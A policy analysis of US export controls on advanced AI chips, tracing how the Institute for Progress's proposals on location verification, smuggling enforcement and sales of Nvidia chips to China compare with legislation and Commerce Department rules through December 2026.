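In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored a tracking bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

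Nvidia then weakened the feasibility objection. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software verifies chips' identity and location for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It relies partly on communication delays, as Grunewald and Fist had proposed, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

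The SIA's "untested" objection still has some merit. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between two data centers in Kuala Lumpur. The requirement also targets cloud companies, while Grunewald and Fist thought most smuggling went through shell companies that bought from resellers. It would miss those buyers unless they posed as cloud providers.

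Grunewald and Fist accepted that stricter customer checks would burden exporters, and they were unsure how going beyond the law would affect a company's competitiveness. But they argued that Nvidia could afford the checks, with a net income of $30 billion in fiscal year 2024, and could sell American customers any chips it withheld from risky ones.

The concern about security and trust is more serious. Hackers might exploit a reporting function built into a chip, and foreign buyers might suspect that Washington could use it to spy on them or switch the chip off. IFP wrote that safeguards should contain no insecure "back doors" or "kill switches", because these would erode trust in American technology. The delay-based check meets that standard fairly well. The owner decides when to run it, Nvidia learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about its work, and the chip keeps running whatever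 the result.

Some of IFP's longer-term ideas, such as renewable operating licenses for chips, are harder to defend on this ground. A customer in Jakarta or Riyadh could reasonably call such a feature a kill switch, no matter how securely Nvidia designed it.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would then have had to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside prohibited countries.

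The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to any foreign country. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, and so could statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America.

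The committee's bill therefore would not guarantee location verification. Rehman objected that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The Malaysian broker had already gotten around that kind of check by renting data center space to show inspectors.

The bill would still let BIS require security features on covered chips wherever they went, whether or not the sale needed a license.

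In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This made one of the three, the Chip Security Act, much more likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

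Scott backed the three measures on December 3, the day of the Nvidia hearing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the text was expected within days. As of December 5, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its effect on smuggling would depend on whether the final text, or Commerce afterward, requires electronic location checks or accepts audits and company statements.

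IFP does not appear to have endorsed the act. Its March 2025 submission predates the bill. Grunewald and Fist described the bill in June without asking Congress to pass it, though they urged Congress to authorize whistleblower rewards. Burga, who was open to mandatory location verification, came closest to supporting the bill.

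## How were IFP's ideas received, and what did the government do instead?

IFP's estimates of how many AI chips China could make or buy attracted more attention than its plan for export controls. When the White House was considering sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, Freifeld's Reuters article *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* quoted Tim Fist of IFP, who said that allowing any meaningful quantity would be "functionally ending the export control regime that we have today". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, agreed in the same article. Two IFP researchers explained their report on these sales in *What Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell Chip to China Would Mean*, a podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In June 2026, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, used IFP's estimates of Huawei's output in testimony to the Senate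 Banking Committee.

IFP's most detailed proposal, conditional export controls, drew little public response. No one appears to have published a rebuttal, and BIS does not appear to have credited IFP in any rule. Several later policies resemble IFP's proposals, but other organizations were recommending similar things at the time, so the resemblance is weak evidence that IFP influenced them.

### Rival advice in spring 2025

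IFP's influence on the debate over the LPP exception is hard to trace. In March 2025, IFP criticized the exception's allowance of about 1,700 H100s per company. On April 29, the AI developer Anthropic asked BIS to lower the allowance, but its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) doesn't cite IFP. On May 8, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggested an allowance of about 300 H100s, because a buyer could set up several shell companies.

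Carnegie's proposed allowance was close to the 200 that Burga had proposed for risky destinations, but Carnegie wanted it to double each year for three years as chips improved. It would then have reached 2,400 H100-equivalents, more than the limit it was meant to tighten. At that level, a smuggler with 60 shell companies could have bought 144,000 a year.

Carnegie mainly recommended keeping the country tiers and fixing them. The whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland could join the top group, India would get a higher cap, and other countries could earn promotion through agreements with Washington. Burga also thought Poland and Iceland could safely receive more chips. Carnegie shared IFP's doubts about adding restrictions one country at a time. BIS had restricted the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected new controls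 there to push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America.

Anthropic defended the rule most strongly. It wanted BIS to keep the rule in force while revising it, since any pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. It also feared that foreign subsidies would draw AI data centers out of the United States. Like IFP, Anthropic supported the H20 ban and more money for BIS. But it called a worldwide license requirement "crucial", while IFP stressed what broad restrictions could cost American companies. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it competes with Chinese developers and depends on a limited supply of chips.

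The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, was closest to IFP on technology. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* recommended location verification to make enforcement simpler and stronger. But IAPS would have put more pressure on foreign governments than IFP, by requiring importing countries, including allies, to uphold US export controls or face strict limits on what they could buy. IAPS also wanted better protection for model weights stored abroad, because a thief who steals a finished model doesn't need the compute to train it.

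Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted fewer controls. In *Trump Administration Reportedly Targeting Key AI Export Regulation*, he called the rule an "immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" and said rescinding it was "the right call". He still worried that the administration might keep the controls on model weights. He and IFP both saw drawbacks in broad restrictions, but IFP's certification program would have added to the bureaucracy he complained about.

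IFP differed from Carnegie and Anthropic mainly in whom it wanted to reward. Carnegie and Anthropic proposed allowing more chips to governments that made commitments. Burga's proposal for IFP would have eased exports for manufacturers that built more secure chips, an approach that would not have required negotiations with dozens of countries.

### The Gulf agreements and the AI Action Plan

The administration began by negotiating with Gulf countries. In the same week that BIS announced the rescission, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that included large chip sales. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements.

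Carnegie had warned that Washington lacked the staff for dozens of such deals and might give away valuable technology for minor concessions. Mittelsteadt told the magazine Reason that the approach could produce "195 country-specific flavors of AI export controls". For IFP, the Gulf approvals were a partial success because they made access depend on security, much as IFP proposed a month later for the AI Exports Program. But the conditions applied to two buyers and gave Nvidia no general reason to build safer chips.

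The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommended that federal agencies explore using location verification to make sure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. This is the closest official match to IFP's March submission for the plan, but the White House received more than 10,000 submissions, and IAPS had also asked for location verification. The plan only recommended exploring the idea, and it did not offer easier export terms to companies that adopted location verification.

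### The H20 reversal

In April 2025, the administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, as IFP wanted. In July, Trump announced a deal to let Nvidia sell it again. By August 10, Nvidia and its rival AMD were reportedly going to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, according to the technology site Windows Central.

The reversal went against IFP's advice in *The H20 Problem*. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and ordered 300,000 more, for a total of 900,000 to 1 million, compared with about 1.3 million in the order IFP had tried to stop. The government's share of the revenue did not make the chips more secure. Democratic Senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer wrote that the deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws", according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage*.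 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, also wrote to the Commerce Department.

Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the H20. IFP thought Beijing might be promoting Chinese chips or holding out for something better.

### The Blackwell report

The better chip was the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's flagship B300. IFP argued against selling it in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published on October 25, 2025. Nvidia had not released the chip, so IFP worked from reported specifications. The B30A would have one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations) instead of the B300's two, and would deliver half the performance at about half the price. It would still have more than 12 times the processing power of the H20.

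Halving each chip's performance would not have held China back much, because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips and could buy twice as many. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster matching a B300 cluster would cost twice as much for networking and 10% more for servers, but 20% less for energy. Servers make up most of the cost, so the total would be about 24% higher. IFP thought Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

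IFP then estimated how much new computing power the United States and China would each obtain in 2026. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. If no American chips reached China and US buyers took their usual 75%, the United States would get about 5.17 million, or 31 times as much as China. The table gives IFP's other scenarios. Supply is "flexible" if manufacturers can make extra chips for China and "fixed" if each chip sold there is one fewer for other buyers.

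| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage, flexible supply | US advantage, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| Ban, with smuggling | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All US chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

IFP's summary compares a 31x lead under a ban with a lead of less than 4x under sales. This makes the choice look starker than it was, because the 31x lead depends on perfect enforcement. With smuggling, the lead under a ban falls to between 11x and 12x. Smugglers would then supply China with the equivalent of 276,000 B300s, more than all Chinese chipmakers combined.

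The smuggling figure comes from Grunewald and Fist's uncertain estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024. If the true number was 15,000, the American lead would be about 26x by the same calculation. With either number, a ban leaves the United States much further ahead than sales do. These figures cover only chips obtained in 2026. IFP put the American lead in AI supercomputing at about fivefold when counting machines already in use.

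#### Would sales keep China dependent?

The main argument for selling the B30A was that Chinese companies would buy it instead of Huawei's chips. Huawei would then lose revenue and develop more slowly, and China would keep depending on American technology.

IFP replied that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand. Analysts expected it to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, only 1% to 2% of American output. Between 5% and 20% of its AI chips were usable, compared with probably 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells, and China made very little high-bandwidth memory. Since Huawei could sell every chip it made, it would not lose customers to a new competitor. Beijing could also reserve part of the market for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

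This is a strong answer for 2026, but it would weaken if Chinese production grew. To stop that growth, IFP wanted the United States and its allies to block all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips, and to enforce the controls on high-bandwidth memory more strictly. Blocking the machine sales depends heavily on the Netherlands, where the leading manufacturer, ASML, is based.

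*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, gives a way to test the longer-term argument. It compares strict enforcement of the controls with letting Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. With strict enforcement, the United States would have 17 times China's compute in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly, and 5 times if it grew quickly. With rentals, it would have 5 times China's compute if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly, and 3 times if it grew quickly. So even if strict controls caused Chinese chipmaking to grow quickly, the American lead would be about as large as it would be with rentals and slow Chinese growth.

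IFP's next report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), states that the administration decided in November 2025 not to allow Blackwell sales to China. IFP wanted this result, but there is no evidence that its October report led to the decision.

### The H200 rule

The new report, published on December 7, 2025, covered the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. IFP estimated that unrestricted exports would cut the American advantage to between 6.7x and 1.2x, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopted FP4, a low-precision number format that Blackwell chips support and the H200 doesn't. Shortly afterward, the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports.

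BIS made the change official on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, exporters applying to sell H200s to China could expect a refusal. BIS would now judge applications for the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips case by case. Exporters had to certify that US supply was sufficient, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check customers and remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

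The H200 rule somewhat resembles a conditional export control, because BIS eased a restriction for sellers that met stated requirements. But BIS eased it for China, the one destination where IFP wanted no such exemption. The supply requirement addressed IFP's concern that exports would take chips from American buyers. The customer checks did less to address IFP's larger worry about China's computing power, since even a law-abiding Chinese AI company would add to it.

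### Subsidiaries and the withdrawn draft

In March 2026, BIS withdrew a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. The draft reportedly covered chip exports worldwide. IFP had wanted to exempt secure chips from this kind of restriction, but the withdrawal left no such restriction on exports to countries such as Malaysia and India.

The shelved rule had also left doubt about whether sales of the most powerful chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that they did, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes as closing that ambiguity. The guidance served IFP's aim of keeping chips from reaching Chinese companies through third countries. It covered subsidiaries that were openly Chinese-owned but did little about shell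 companies that hid their owners.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centers. In its December 2025 response on the AI Exports Program, IFP had noted that no measure in force addressed this. On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a license requirement for exporters that supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

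Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. BIS adds together data centers that operate as a linked system. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, they total 15.8 million TPP and the rule applies, but if they are separate, each stays below the threshold. Cloud companies already above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a license.

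This closes a gap that location verification could not. But in the same rule, BIS added a license requirement for five countries and left out India and the Philippines, which Burga had also considered possible diversion hotspots. Smugglers can therefore move to countries the requirement doesn't cover, as Carnegie had predicted.

The rule's exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers fits IFP's preference for data centers run by American companies. Unlike the exemption IFP proposed, the exclusion gives a Malaysian company no benefit for choosing chips with better security.

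The immediate pressure for the rule came from a controversy around Nvidia's Jensen Huang over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that controversy. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Neither account mentions IFP.

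The Megaspeed case also bears on IFP's enforcement proposals. According to reports that Rhodium summarizes, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also waited months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive controlled US goods. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on November 23, after the scandal broke. If the reports are right, a bigger budget would not have solved the problem. IFP's proposal to let private individuals sue violators might have helped more, because they could have sued without waiting for BIS to act.

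As of December 5, 2026, BIS had not issued a separate general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. It is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027.
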